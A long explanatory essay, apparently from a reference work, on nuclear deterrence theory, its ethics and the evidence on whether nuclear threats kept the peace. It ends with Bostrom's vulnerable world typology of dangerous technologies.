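Fear alone can make a first strike tempting. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar may prefer to leave quietly, and the householder may want him to, but each might shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling examined whether two rational players could end up attacking for this reason, with a small initial chance of attack growing as each allowed for the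 other's fear. Secure second-strike forces, which can survive an attack and retaliate, weaken this reasoning because striking first no longer protects the attacker.

### The credibility problem

If deterrence fails and a nuclear attack destroys most of a country, retaliation would kill millions of people who had no part in the decision to attack, and it would not save the victims. The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985) that retaliating would not be rational even as a matter of self-interest. If the attacker works this out in advance, it has no reason to fear retaliation.

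This problem may be less serious than it looks when the attack is on the defender's own cities. In the example above, a 1% chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attack, and no attacker could be 99% sure that the survivors would not retaliate. The problem is harder when a country promises to protect its allies. During the Cold War, the United States threatened to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe. Carrying out that threat would have exposed American cities that were still intact to Soviet retaliation.

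A defender could try to bluff, but spies might discover the bluff. *Devil's bargains and the real world* (Lewis, 1984) lists other ways to deter without intending to retaliate, such as making retaliation automatic, creating fear of uncontrolled rage, or leaving the enemy unsure what might happen. A government can also stake its reputation on a threat, which gives it a reason to carry the threat out. Someone making a threat may therefore benefit from having fewer options or from seeming irrational.

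### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's own answer relied on uncertainty. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his story of two quarrelling climbers roped together near the edge of a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since that would kill both of them, but one of them can move closer to the edge, where either might slip. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Using such a threat to pressure an opponent is known as brinkmanship.

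The game of Chicken shows how a threat is supposed to prevent a catastrophe. Two drivers, A and B, speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| A drives on | 10, −10 | −1,000, −1,000 |

A cannot credibly promise to drive on whatever happens, because if B also drives on, A loses 10 by swerving but 1,000 by crashing. An international crisis may instead have only a chance *r* of getting out of control. If B yields, it loses 10. If it stands firm, it loses 1,000 with probability *r* and otherwise gains 10, assuming A then backs down. Standing firm is therefore worth 10(1 − *r*) − 1,000*r* on average, which equals −10 when *r* is 20/1,010, or about 2%. B should stand firm only if the risk is lower than that.

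A may be willing to accept a higher risk than B. If A values winning at 40 and yielding at −40, the same calculation gives A a threshold of 80/1,040, or 7.7%. A can therefore credibly keep up a 3% risk that B should not accept, even though A would never choose certain disaster. On this theory, the side with more at stake tends to win.

That result requires each side to know roughly how much risk there is and how much the other will accept. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans closest to the decisions put the chance of war anywhere from 1% to 50%. A leader willing to accept a 2% risk would have stood firm on the lowest estimate and yielded on the highest. If both sides underestimate the danger, or each expects the other to give in, they may both keep going until an accident happens. The risk from brinkmanship also accumulates over repeated crises. If each of 35 crises carries a 2% risk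 of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster in all of them is only about 49%.

The theory still has supporters. In August 2026, an article in War Room, published by the US Army War College, recommended Schelling's approach as a way for the United States to deter China when people doubt American resolve.

### The doomsday machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, described an extreme form of automatic retaliation. He imagined a doomsday machine buried deep underground and connected to sensors all over the United States. If a computer detects, say, five nuclear explosions on American territory, the machine destroys all human life. The credibility problem disappears because nobody has to decide whether to retaliate.

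Kahn thought such a machine could be more frightening, more certain to respond and perhaps cheaper than an ordinary arsenal. He still rejected it because nobody could control it once it had started, and a single failure would kill too many people too automatically. An accident, or an enemy who didn't believe in the machine, could end humanity. He argued that even if it made war less likely than any other deterrent, one would still have to consider the consequences of failure.

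The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, from the 1980s, resembled it in one respect: it could send launch orders to missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, though, officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch. The Soviet government also kept the system secret, so it couldn't deter anyone who hadn't heard of it.

Kahn then asked how many lives a country should be willing to risk, if risking everyone's was unacceptable. He guessed that the United States and its allies would reluctantly accept the possibility of one or two hundred million deaths.

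### Frequent wars or rare extreme ones?

As an illustration, suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be a 2% chance each year of a conventional war that kills 50 million people, for an expected loss of one million lives a year (0.02 × 50 million). Suppose also that nuclear deterrence prevents this war but creates a small annual chance of a nuclear war that kills one billion. If that chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is also one million lives a year (0.001 × 1 billion), so deterrence saves lives on average only if the chance is lower.

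The general formula for the break-even risk is

annual chance of conventional war × deaths in it ÷ deaths in a nuclear war.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even chance of nuclear war per year |
|---|---|
| Original illustration | 0.1% |
| The conventional war kills 10 million | 0.02% |
| The chance of the conventional war is 0.56% a year | 0.028% |
| Deterrence prevents only half of the conventional wars | 0.05% |
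| The nuclear war kills 360 million | 0.28% |
| The nuclear war kills 5 billion | 0.02% |

The 0.56% comes from Clauset's estimate of a 43% chance per century of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, which suggests that 2% is too high. The last two rows use the death tolls that Xia and her colleagues calculated for the largest nuclear war, with and without the famine. The forecasters' median estimates for a nuclear war killing at least 10 million people were between about 0.05% and 0.25% a year, so the original break-even point lies within the range of informed estimates. The case for deterrence is helped by the fact that many of the wars they had in mind would kill far fewer than a billion people, but weakened by lower estimates for conventional war.

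Suppose also that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. If only people alive today count, this raises the expected toll of a nuclear war only from 1 billion to 1.007 billion, and the break-even risk stays just under 0.1%. If Bostrom's 10^16 future lives also count, the expected toll is ten trillion, and deterrence is worthwhile only if the risk of nuclear war is below one in ten million a year. No one could show that the risk is that low. But if humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction in every century anyway, as in Thorstad's example, its expected future is only about four centuries long. With a population of one billion and lives of a hundred years, that is four billion future lives, and the break-even risk returns to almost 0.1%.

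The calculation assumes that nuclear weapons prevent the conventional war, which historians dispute. It also treats a billion deaths as exactly twenty times as bad as 50 million. Someone who fears that the larger war could end civilisation permanently should give it more weight than that.

Experience is unlikely to show in time whether deterrence saves lives overall. In the illustration, the chance of at least one huge conventional war over fifty years is 64% without deterrence, while the chance of a nuclear war with deterrence is only 5% if the annual risk is 0.1%. Most people who lived under deterrence would therefore see it as a success, even if on average it caused as many deaths as it prevented.

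### Can it be right to intend what it would be wrong to do?

If the calculation favours deterrence and bluffing won't work, the country needs leaders who really intend to retaliate. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) argued that forming this intention could be right even though acting on it would be wrong.

He called the relevant cases "special deterrent situations". In these, a sincere intention to harm innocent people would very probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack, and nothing else is likely to. The threatened harm is not much greater than the harm of the attack, and there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate if the attack came anyway. Suppose an attack would kill 100 million people and retaliation would kill another 100 million. If the intention reduces the chance of an attack from 10% to 0.1%, expected deaths fall from 10 million to 200,000 (0.001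 × 200 million), even though retaliating after an attack would only double the deaths.

This conflicts with a principle most moral philosophers had taken for granted, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong. A man who plans a murder is not excused if his victim dies of a heart attack first. The principle seems to cover conditional intentions too, since a man who resolves to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again is no less guilty even if the insult never comes. Kenny applied the principle to nuclear weapons, arguing that because it would be wrong to use them against cities, it is wrong to intend to.

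Kavka replied that a deterrent intention is unusual because its purpose is to ensure that nobody acts on it. Most intentions affect the world only by leading to the intended act, so it makes sense to judge them by that act. A deterrent intention also affects what the enemy does, and a moral judgement that ignores this leaves out the reason for having the intention. Someone who wants to form such an intention may have no desire to kill anyone. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, also rejects the argument from wrongful intentions, although he thinks other moral arguments against nuclear deterrence are strong.

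Even if Kavka is right about what leaders should intend, they may be unable to intend it. A rational and moral person who knows there will be conclusive reasons not to retaliate cannot sincerely intend to retaliate. He can promise himself that he will, but he knows he won't when the time comes. To protect his country, he would have to make himself less rational or less moral, or let someone who already is take charge.

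Kavka accepted that few real situations would meet all his conditions, since bluffing usually has some chance of working. But many strategists say nuclear deterrence requires a real intention to retaliate, and if they are right, the paradox applies to actual policy.

### Gauthier's defence of retaliation, and why he withdrew it

In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier tried to remove the paradox by arguing that retaliation would be rational. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) sets out his reasoning. A rational person chooses whatever best serves her aims, so if becoming someone who retaliates serves them best, it is rational to become that person. Nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so retaliating must be rational too. On this view, people should choose the best overall disposition and then act on it, even when a particular act makes things worse.

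MacIntosh thought this looked like arguing that something must be true because it would be useful if it were. He also reports Mark Vorobej's objection that a disposition to retaliate is best before an attack, but a disposition not to retaliate is best afterward, when deterrence has already failed. A person who always adopts the best disposition will therefore change her mind after the attack, and a well-informed enemy will expect her to. Gauthier could reply that the whole point was to be someone who doesn't reconsider, but after the attack she has no reason to remain that kind of person.

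Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, gave up his defence of carrying out nuclear threats but kept part of the theory behind it, which he tested on a puzzle of Kavka's. A billionaire who is very good at reading minds will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day. By morning you will already have the money or not, so drinking gains you nothing. Kavka concluded that you would have no reason to drink the toxin and therefore could not sincerely intend to.

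Gauthier thought that you should drink the toxin. His new test compares carrying out a commitment with never having made it. Someone who drinks the toxin has a day's illness and a million dollars, which is better than having neither. Someone who carries out a failed threat is worse off than if she had never made it, so carrying it out fails the test. Carrying out a threat can still pass as part of a wider policy. A company that always retaliates when a competitor cuts its prices may lose money on one occasion but gain overall.

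A policy of making threats cannot justify one that would bring disaster on the person who carries it out, because the loss would outweigh everything she had gained from her other threats. Gauthier concluded that a rational person "cannot sincerely and wittingly issue an apocalyptic threat". He admitted that such a threat might be the only thing that could save her, and that she would be unable to make it because she was rational.

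### Lewis's reply

David Lewis agreed with Kavka and thought that Gauthier's first argument tried to solve a problem that didn't exist. Forming an intention to retaliate and retaliating are different acts, so a policy of threatening retaliation can be right even if carrying out the threat after the policy failed would be wrong.

It may still seem strange that one person could deserve both judgements. If American deterrence works as Kavka described, the officers in the missile fields have protected their country in the best way possible and are also ready to commit a massacre purely for revenge. Lewis thought we can say both things about them, and that only a God who had to send each of them to heaven or hell would need a single verdict.

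Lewis also denied that real nuclear deterrence is paradoxical. Kavka's case requires the survivors to know that retaliation would be useless, and he argued that no president could know this. After a large attack, a president would know of many explosions, but not how much of the country was left, whether the enemy had more missiles ready, or whether a counterattack might stop the war. Some counterattack might be the best gamble available, and it would then be right both to intend it and to carry it out. Lewis added that an intention to retaliate only when it might do some good would deter any enemy, since even a strike aimed only at the enemy's remaining missiles would kill a great many people.

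Kavka and Kenny objected that there must still be an ultimate threat in the background to answer an all-out attack on cities in kind. Lewis replied that nobody could recognise an all-out attack while it was happening, and that if leaders did intend pure revenge, they were wrong to do so, because deterrence was possible without it.

Lewis's reply persuasively describes what leaders ought to intend, but it depends heavily on their ignorance. Each British prime minister writes a sealed letter telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A prime minister who orders retaliation must decide in advance, for a situation in which little may be left to protect. The commander would still not be certain that nothing remained, but this case is much closer to Kavka's than Lewis's is.

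### Deterrence without nuclear winter

Lewis pointed out that in the late 1940s the United States thought it could deter Stalin with an arsenal that was "puny" by later standards. If a small arsenal is enough, governments could maintain deterrence while greatly reducing the harm if it fails. Perkovich (2020), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that nuclear states have usually asked how many weapons are enough to deter an enemy. He thinks every country would benefit from reducing the arsenals and war plans most likely to damage the world's climate and food supply.

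Baum's proposal for "winter-safe deterrence" would limit the world to about 50 nuclear weapons of the size used on Hiroshima, shared among all the nuclear states, so five to ten countries could have five to ten weapons each. He chose this limit because some studies had predicted a global famine after a war with 100 such weapons, and because he thinks even a small chance of permanently ruining civilisation justifies great caution. The limit is very cautious if Reisner's team is right that most of the soot would stay too low to cool the planet.

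Other weapons would have to make up for the missing nuclear ones. Baum considered several and found serious problems with all of them. Conventional forces do their damage gradually, so relying on them might mean more frequent, smaller wars. Fast long-range missiles with conventional warheads could look like a nuclear attack on radar, and enough of them might destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike. Neutron bombs exploded high above a city would kill people with radiation while starting few fires, but people could shelter from them. He thought the most promising options were neutron bombs, nuclear explosions at high altitude to disable electrical equipment, and germs or toxins that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax and ricin.

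The biological weapons provoked most of the criticism. Baum's *Debate Page* lists replies by specialists with titles such as *Bioweapons not an alternative to nuclear weapons* and *Physics favors deterrence; biology doesn't*. An international treaty bans these weapons. Anthrax also does badly on Baum's test that the enemy must not be able to defend itself, since a government with warning could stockpile antibiotics. In *On winter-safe deterrence and biological weapons*, Baum (2015) accepted that the whole idea might prove infeasible but thought it still deserved investigation.

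A more basic objection is that tiny arsenals could make a first strike more tempting. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each weapon, and the chances are independent, it has a 59% chance of destroying all five weapons in a small arsenal but only a 0.5% chance of destroying all fifty in a larger one. Baum acknowledges this problem and adds that inspections to enforce the limit might make it worse, presumably by revealing where the weapons are. Cheating would also matter more. Twenty hidden warheads would add little to an arsenal of 1,500, but would be decisive against a country with five. Most estimates of the smallest arsenal a single country needs to deter an attack are between 100 and 500 weapons, though the lowest is ten that would survive a first strike.

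Instability might still be worth accepting. Suppose large arsenals bring a 0.1% annual chance of a war that kills a billion people, while a war with small arsenals would kill 100 million. Small arsenals would then kill fewer people on average unless they made nuclear war more than ten times as likely. But if small arsenals also failed to prevent the conventional war in the earlier illustration, its one million expected deaths a year would cancel the whole benefit. Baum would probably still choose small arsenals, because he gives great weight to a permanent collapse of civilisation. He concedes, though, that even a war with 50 weapons might start a new arms race and then a larger nuclear war.

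## Did nuclear threats keep the peace?

The great powers fought two world wars between 1914 and 1945 and have not fought a third. Many people credit nuclear weapons, claiming that without them at least two great powers would have fought a major war against each other since 1945. They do not claim that the world has been peaceful. *Wars since 1945. An Introduction* points out that the term "long peace" ignores the wars of the Congo, Angola, Ethiopia and many other countries.

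Even the narrow claim needs a qualification, because Chinese troops fought American, British and French troops in the Korean War of 1950–53. Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace: A Reconsideration*, note that the standard list of great powers includes China from 1950, so on that list the peace began only in 1953. China had no nuclear weapons until 1964, so the war is compatible with the idea that nuclear states avoid fighting each other. But American nuclear weapons alone did not keep China out of the war.

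### The case for nuclear weapons

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that governments start wars when they think they can win with tolerable losses. Before 1945, they could often persuade themselves of this. In his view, even a small chance of nuclear retaliation outweighs anything an attacker could gain, and no plan can reliably remove that chance. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes his conclusion that the probability of major war between nuclear states "approaches zero".

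John Lewis Gaddis, the historian who named the long peace, thought nuclear weapons were only part of the reason for it. According to E-International Relations, he thought the weapons had removed the optimism that leads governments into war. According to History News Network, he also believed the postwar powers had "lucked into" a stable system that nobody had designed.

Optimism matters because conventional war is hard to predict. In 1914, many leaders expected a short war. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Interplay Between the International System and the Global Nuclear Order* argues that nuclear weapons, by contrast, left no doubt about their effects, so leaders had less reason to gamble on surprising a complacent enemy.

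The behaviour of leaders in crises gives this argument some support. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both feared nuclear war and made concessions to avoid it. But that crisis was about nuclear missiles, so the weapons helped cause the danger as well as contain it. The earlier crises over Berlin are better evidence, because the main dispute was about who would control the city.

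### Would the peace have lasted anyway?

The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that four things other than nuclear weapons would have prevented a third world war. Leaders remembered the Second World War. The United States and the Soviet Union, the two strongest states, were largely satisfied with what they had won. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over direct conquest. And everyone believed that a small war between the superpowers could grow into an intolerable one, with or without nuclear weapons.

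Mueller's best evidence is the productive capacity of the American economy. During the Second World War, the United States supplied the Soviet Union with more than 400,000 trucks and 12,000 combat vehicles while fighting Germany and Japan. Even if Stalin had overrun Western Europe, he could not have stopped the Americans from mobilising again and wearing him down over several years. Mueller cites evidence that Stalin understood this and deeply respected American industry.

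But Japan attacked the United States in 1941 despite its economic strength, hoping that Americans would lose the will to fight. A later Soviet leader could have made the same bet. Russia apparently expected a quick victory when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, which shows that the memory of the Second World War does not reliably prevent this kind of optimism. Mueller's explanation works well for the years when neither superpower wanted to change much by force, but it is weaker for a crisis in which one of them did.

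Other writers credit the peace to the balance between two dominant powers. Mearsheimer, in *Back to the Future* (1990), combined this explanation with the nuclear one. With two great powers, only one pair can fight a great-power war, and each can concentrate on watching the other. The great powers have not fought since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so a two-power balance cannot be necessary for peace. It may still have helped before 1991, and American superiority may have discouraged challengers for some time afterwards.

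Economic change is another possible explanation for the peace. War on the Rocks describes the view that conquest is no longer profitable because wealth now comes more from technology than from land. Many people also argue that trading partners have too much to lose from war. But trade cannot explain the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union, which traded very little, and extensive trade between countries didn't prevent them from going to war in 1914.

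The political scientist Nina Tannenwald offered a moral explanation in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), arguing that officials, especially in the United States, came to see the first use of nuclear weapons as illegitimate as well as risky. The best evidence is that the United States did not use them in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, even though neither enemy had nuclear weapons of its own. Sceptics answer that the weapons had little military use in those wars and that using them would have set a dangerous precedent. The public may not share the taboo. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, most of the Americans surveyed approved of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city if it would save 20,000 American soldiers.

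A taboo against using nuclear weapons could explain why nobody has used them since 1945, but not why great powers have avoided conventional war with each other. An absolute taboo would even weaken deterrence, because a government certain that its enemy would never use nuclear weapons would have no reason to fear them.

Great powers also avoided major war for decades before nuclear weapons existed. Siverson and Ward compare the period since 1947 with the years from 1871 to 1913. Each included one war between great powers in East Asia, if the Korean War counts as one. The earlier period averaged 19.9 pairs of great powers that could have fought, compared with 11.8 from 1947 to 2000. The First World War followed in 1914, so a long peace may be weak evidence that peace will continue.

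### What the statistics show

Political scientists have tried to answer this question by comparing pairs of states. For each pair in each year, they record whether the two states fought, then check whether fighting was rarer when both had nuclear weapons. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) found that the odds of war were much lower when both states had them, although these pairs took more risks in smaller disputes. When only one state had nuclear weapons, both disputes and war were more likely.

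Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller used Rauchhaus's data and code to reproduce his results. Bell and Miller (2013) then reported that a computational error had exaggerated the deterrent effect several million times. In their full paper, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), they wrote that the earlier results implied pairs of nuclear states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Using what they considered better methods, they found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars. Nuclear pairs were also no more prone to small conflicts, after accounting for how often the two states had fought before they got nuclear weapons.

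They did find more small conflicts between nuclear and non-nuclear states, perhaps because nuclear states acquire wider interests and quarrel with new opponents. That result is also disputed. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* reanalyses the data and finds that the result depends on questionable assumptions. It also finds that other states are less likely to target nuclear states in military disputes. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, likewise found that the opponents of nuclear states were more restrained in using violence in crises from 1945 to 2000, although nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

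A finding of "not significantly less likely" does not rule out an effect of nuclear weapons. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) uses data for 1954–2010 that include only 44 pairs of nuclear states, observed for a total of 1,115 years. More than half of these pairs, including Britain and France, had no military disputes. Across all pairs of states, disputes occurred in about 0.5% of the yearly observations. If one dispute in twenty became a war, we would expect about 0.3 wars in 1,115 years of observing ordinary pairs. Finding no wars among the nuclear pairs would therefore be very weak evidence that nuclear weapons prevent war, and a single war could change the result.

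Another problem is that states tend to build nuclear weapons because they have dangerous enemies. On Bailo and Goldsmith's scale of conflict, nuclear pairs average 0.25 and pairs without nuclear weapons average 0.01. This 25-fold difference does not measure the bomb's effect, because the second group includes pairs such as Tanzania and Turkey, which have little reason to fight. Researchers can adjust for distance, military strength and past wars, but they cannot easily measure how much a government feared a future attack when it decided to build the bomb.

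### Defending is easier than coercing

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) asked a narrower question, whether nuclear weapons help a state force others to give something up. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, examines 210 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. A threat counted as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017) also reports their results for 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995.

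| | Nuclear states | Non-nuclear states |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% |
| Predicted success rate, other factors equal | 29% | 41% |
| Threats accompanied by a show of force | 78% | 74% |
| Territorial disputes that brought concessions | 35% | 36% |

After Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for other factors, the difference in success rates was too uncertain to show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but they also found no sign that the weapons help. A nuclear bomb cannot free hostages or seize a city intact, and if an attacker used one to win a limited dispute, the harm to itself would far outweigh the gain. Britain's nuclear weapons did not persuade Argentina to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982. A threat to use nuclear weapons in defence is easier to believe, because the defender's survival may be at stake.

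However, there are few cases to judge from. Nuclear states succeeded only ten times, and three of those successes were a single demand, that Serb forces withdraw their heavy guns from Sarajevo, counted once each for the United States, Britain and France. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, the political scientist Dan Reiter counts only 19 overt nuclear threats. In most of the other cases, nuclear weapons may have mattered no more than a traffic officer's gun matters to passing drivers.

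Matthew Kroenig used a different list of crises and reached the opposite conclusion, that states with larger nuclear arsenals than their opponents tend to win. He defended it on the academic blog Duck of Minerva. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85% of the crises on his list contain no coercive threat. His list includes the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviets.

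Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think that both sides neglect how disputes become crises. Suppose a nuclear state has 100 disputes. The other side gives way before any threat in 60 of them, and after a threat in eight of the remaining 40. A non-nuclear state with 100 disputes might win only ten without a threat and 29 of the remaining 90 with one. The nuclear state's threats succeed less often, at 20% compared with 32%, but it wins 68 disputes while the non-nuclear state wins 39. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this with a model that estimates both whether a state makes a threat and whether the threat works, and their conclusion did not change. Such a model still depends on assumptions about unrecorded disputes.

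The same difficulty is worse for deterrence. A list of threats can show that nuclear states often fail to coerce, but it can't include the wars that nuclear weapons prevented. Sechser and Fuhrmann's results are therefore compatible with strong nuclear deterrence but are not direct evidence for it.

### Small wars between nuclear states

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested that a stable nuclear balance might make smaller wars more likely, an idea now called the stability–instability paradox. If each side is confident that neither will start a nuclear war, both can fight a limited war without much fear of catastrophe. Robert Jervis replied that neither side could be sure of keeping such a war under control, so the danger of escalation would discourage small wars too.

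In Robert Powell's model, which Bailo and Goldsmith use, a challenger that uses more force is more likely to win a limited war but also more likely to cause a nuclear one. The risk of nuclear war helps a weak state that cares more about the dispute than its stronger opponent does. The weak state can start a small fight, knowing that the opponent will hesitate to use its full strength. In Snyder's account, by contrast, small wars happen because the risk of nuclear war seems low.

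Nuclear states have fought wars with each other, and the standard example is the Kargil war of 1999. A year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India drove them back without sending forces across the line. The conflict stayed small, but it killed more than 1,000 people, enough to count as a war in most data sets.

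Scholars dispute why India held back. S. Paul Kapur cites the Indian army chief at the time, who said political leaders wanted international support. Šumit Ganguly thinks this cannot have been the main reason, because the public was angry and an election was coming. He infers that India feared Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith conclude that the available evidence cannot settle the argument.

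Another test compared India and Pakistan with an artificial pair, a weighted mixture of other pairs of states whose history of conflict had been similar before 1990, when Pakistan is usually thought to have acquired the bomb. After 1990, India and Pakistan fought more than the artificial pair, as the paradox predicts. The same method showed no such increase between China and India, or between the United States and North Korea. Powell's model predicts calm between China and India, because neither cared enough about their border dispute, but it predicts more conflict between the United States and North Korea. One clear success in three cases is weak support for a general law, and the data stop in 2010.

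Later crises between India and Pakistan show both the restraint and its limits. In 2019, after a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, Indian aircraft bombed a site inside undisputed Pakistani territory. Pakistan then shot down an Indian jet but returned the pilot. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, the two countries fought for four days and struck each other's air bases with missiles and drones before agreeing to a ceasefire. Perkovich wrote in 2017 that Pakistan's arsenal deterred major punitive operations in its heartland. India has still not invaded, but its strikes have become deeper and heavier. A theory that explains both the fighting and the restraint is hard to refute, and we can't use it to predict how much further the next crisis could go.

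In the war in Ukraine, Russia has made nuclear threats against states that have stayed out of the fighting. When Russia invaded in February 2022, President Putin warned outsiders not to interfere. NATO countries sent weapons but not combat troops, and President Biden said that direct conflict with Russia would mean a third world war. Russia did not mount a campaign against the supply bases in neighbouring NATO countries. Mutual fear of nuclear war explains both decisions well, although NATO also had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine, and Russia had little strength to spare for another enemy.

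Russia's threats did much less to prevent actions below that line. NATO countries sent tanks, fighter aircraft and long-range missiles they had initially withheld, and in 2024 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, seized part of Russia's Kursk region. The threats may have delayed some weapons, but they did not make Ukraine give in. This pattern fits Sechser and Fuhrmann's distinction between defence and coercion. It is also consistent with the argument in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026) that earlier statistical studies gave mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflicts. Counting only direct wars between nuclear states can make a rivalry look more peaceful than it is.

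### Would more nuclear states mean fewer wars?

If nuclear weapons prevent war, war might become rarer as more countries get them. Waltz (1981) argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that more might be better, provided that the weapons spread slowly. He was right that they would. He counted seven nuclear states after 35 years, including India and Israel. Since then, Pakistan and North Korea have joined, and South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them.

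In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate, Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan disagree about who controls the weapons. Waltz focuses on states, arguing that a government that could lose its cities has every reason to be careful, and that a few weapons that can survive an attack are enough to deter even a much stronger enemy. Sagan focuses on the organisations inside states, where officers may favour attacking an enemy before it grows stronger, or neglect the expensive work of protecting weapons from a first strike. He adds that new nuclear states may lack adequate controls against accidents and unauthorised use. Waltz replies that a small arsenal is easier to guard than a large one.

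Kargil partly supports each of them. The war stayed limited, as Waltz would expect. But Nawaz Sharif, then Pakistan's prime minister, later said his army had not told him the full plan. The generals dispute this, but if he was right, the government supposed to weigh the nuclear danger did not know what risk it was taking.

The period before a country has a secure arsenal is also dangerous. Beardsley and Asal found that states with nuclear weapons programmes were more likely to be involved in crises. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Waltz's argument applies best to states that already have weapons their enemies cannot destroy, and trying to build them may cause the kind of war he expects them to prevent.

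More nuclear states also mean more relationships that can go wrong. Two states form one pair, nine form 36, and fifteen would form 105. Most of those pairs would have no serious quarrel, but Waltz's argument holds only if deterrence works in every hostile pair.

### Fewer wars is not the same as safety

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once while Waltz has to be right every time. That applies to whether deterrence will ever fail, but not to whether nuclear weapons have made war less frequent. They could have prevented many wars even if deterrence sometimes fails.

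Suppose nuclear weapons cut the chance of a major war between great powers from 2% a year to 0.2%. The chance of at least one such war in a century then falls from 87% to 18%. Few people would consider that safe, because such a war could be nuclear.

To show that deterrence lowered the rate of war, historians would need evidence of what leaders would have done without it. The best evidence would be records from the time showing that a government wanted to attack another great power, thought it could win a conventional war, and held back because of nuclear weapons. Memoirs are a poor substitute. Perkovich notes that President Truman later suggested he had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 by threatening to use the bomb, a threat he never made. Statistical comparisons of nuclear rivals with similar non-nuclear ones could help, but there are very few good matches.

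Showing that deterrence is safe requires evidence about the absolute risk of nuclear war. Keeping that risk below 1% per century means keeping the annual risk at about 0.01% or less. Establishing this at the usual 95% confidence level from the absence of nuclear war alone would take about 30,000 years. A faster answer would require studying how warning systems fail, how well governments control their weapons and how leaders behave in crises, and then showing that future governments will do at least as well.

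"Indefinitely" is an even harder standard, because any constant annual risk, however small, eventually leads to war. The total stays limited only if the risk keeps falling. If the risk were 1% this century and halved every century after that, the total would never exceed 2%. *Beyond Waltz's Nuclear World* argues that fear of destruction cannot be a permanent basis for international order, and that nuclear states must build trust instead. Trust could lower the risk, though rivals who already trusted each other would need deterrence less.

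Mueller thought that nuclear weapons had neither kept the peace nor seriously threatened it. People who give the weapons most of the credit for peace will find it harder to argue that they are safe. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a model in which conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. If the model is right, some of the protection against conventional war comes from the danger of nuclear war, and a government that removed that danger would also lose that protection.

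## Can threats restrain dangerous technologies other than nuclear weapons?

Nuclear deterrence has some unusual advantages. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, a missile attack usually reveals who launched it, and every government that might launch one has cities that others could destroy in retaliation. Other dangerous technologies lack some or all of these advantages.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) sorts technologies by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (useful but also harmful). A black ball is a technology that would by default devastate any civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom defines devastation as killing at least 15% of the world's population or cutting world economic output by more than half for over a decade. "By default" means in a world like ours, where police cannot prevent every crime,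 no authority can make all states cooperate, and at least a few people would destroy civilisation if they could.

| Bostrom's type | What makes it dangerous | Why threats fail |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, "easy nukes" | Many individuals could cause mass destruction | Some culprits are unknown or have nothing they fear losing |
| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful states gain by attacking first | The victim may be unable to retaliate, and holding back may not bring safety |
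| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | Many people each gain from doing a little harm | No single act justifies a large punishment, and the punishers do the same harm |
| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | The technology has a danger nobody foresaw | Nobody knows which act to forbid |

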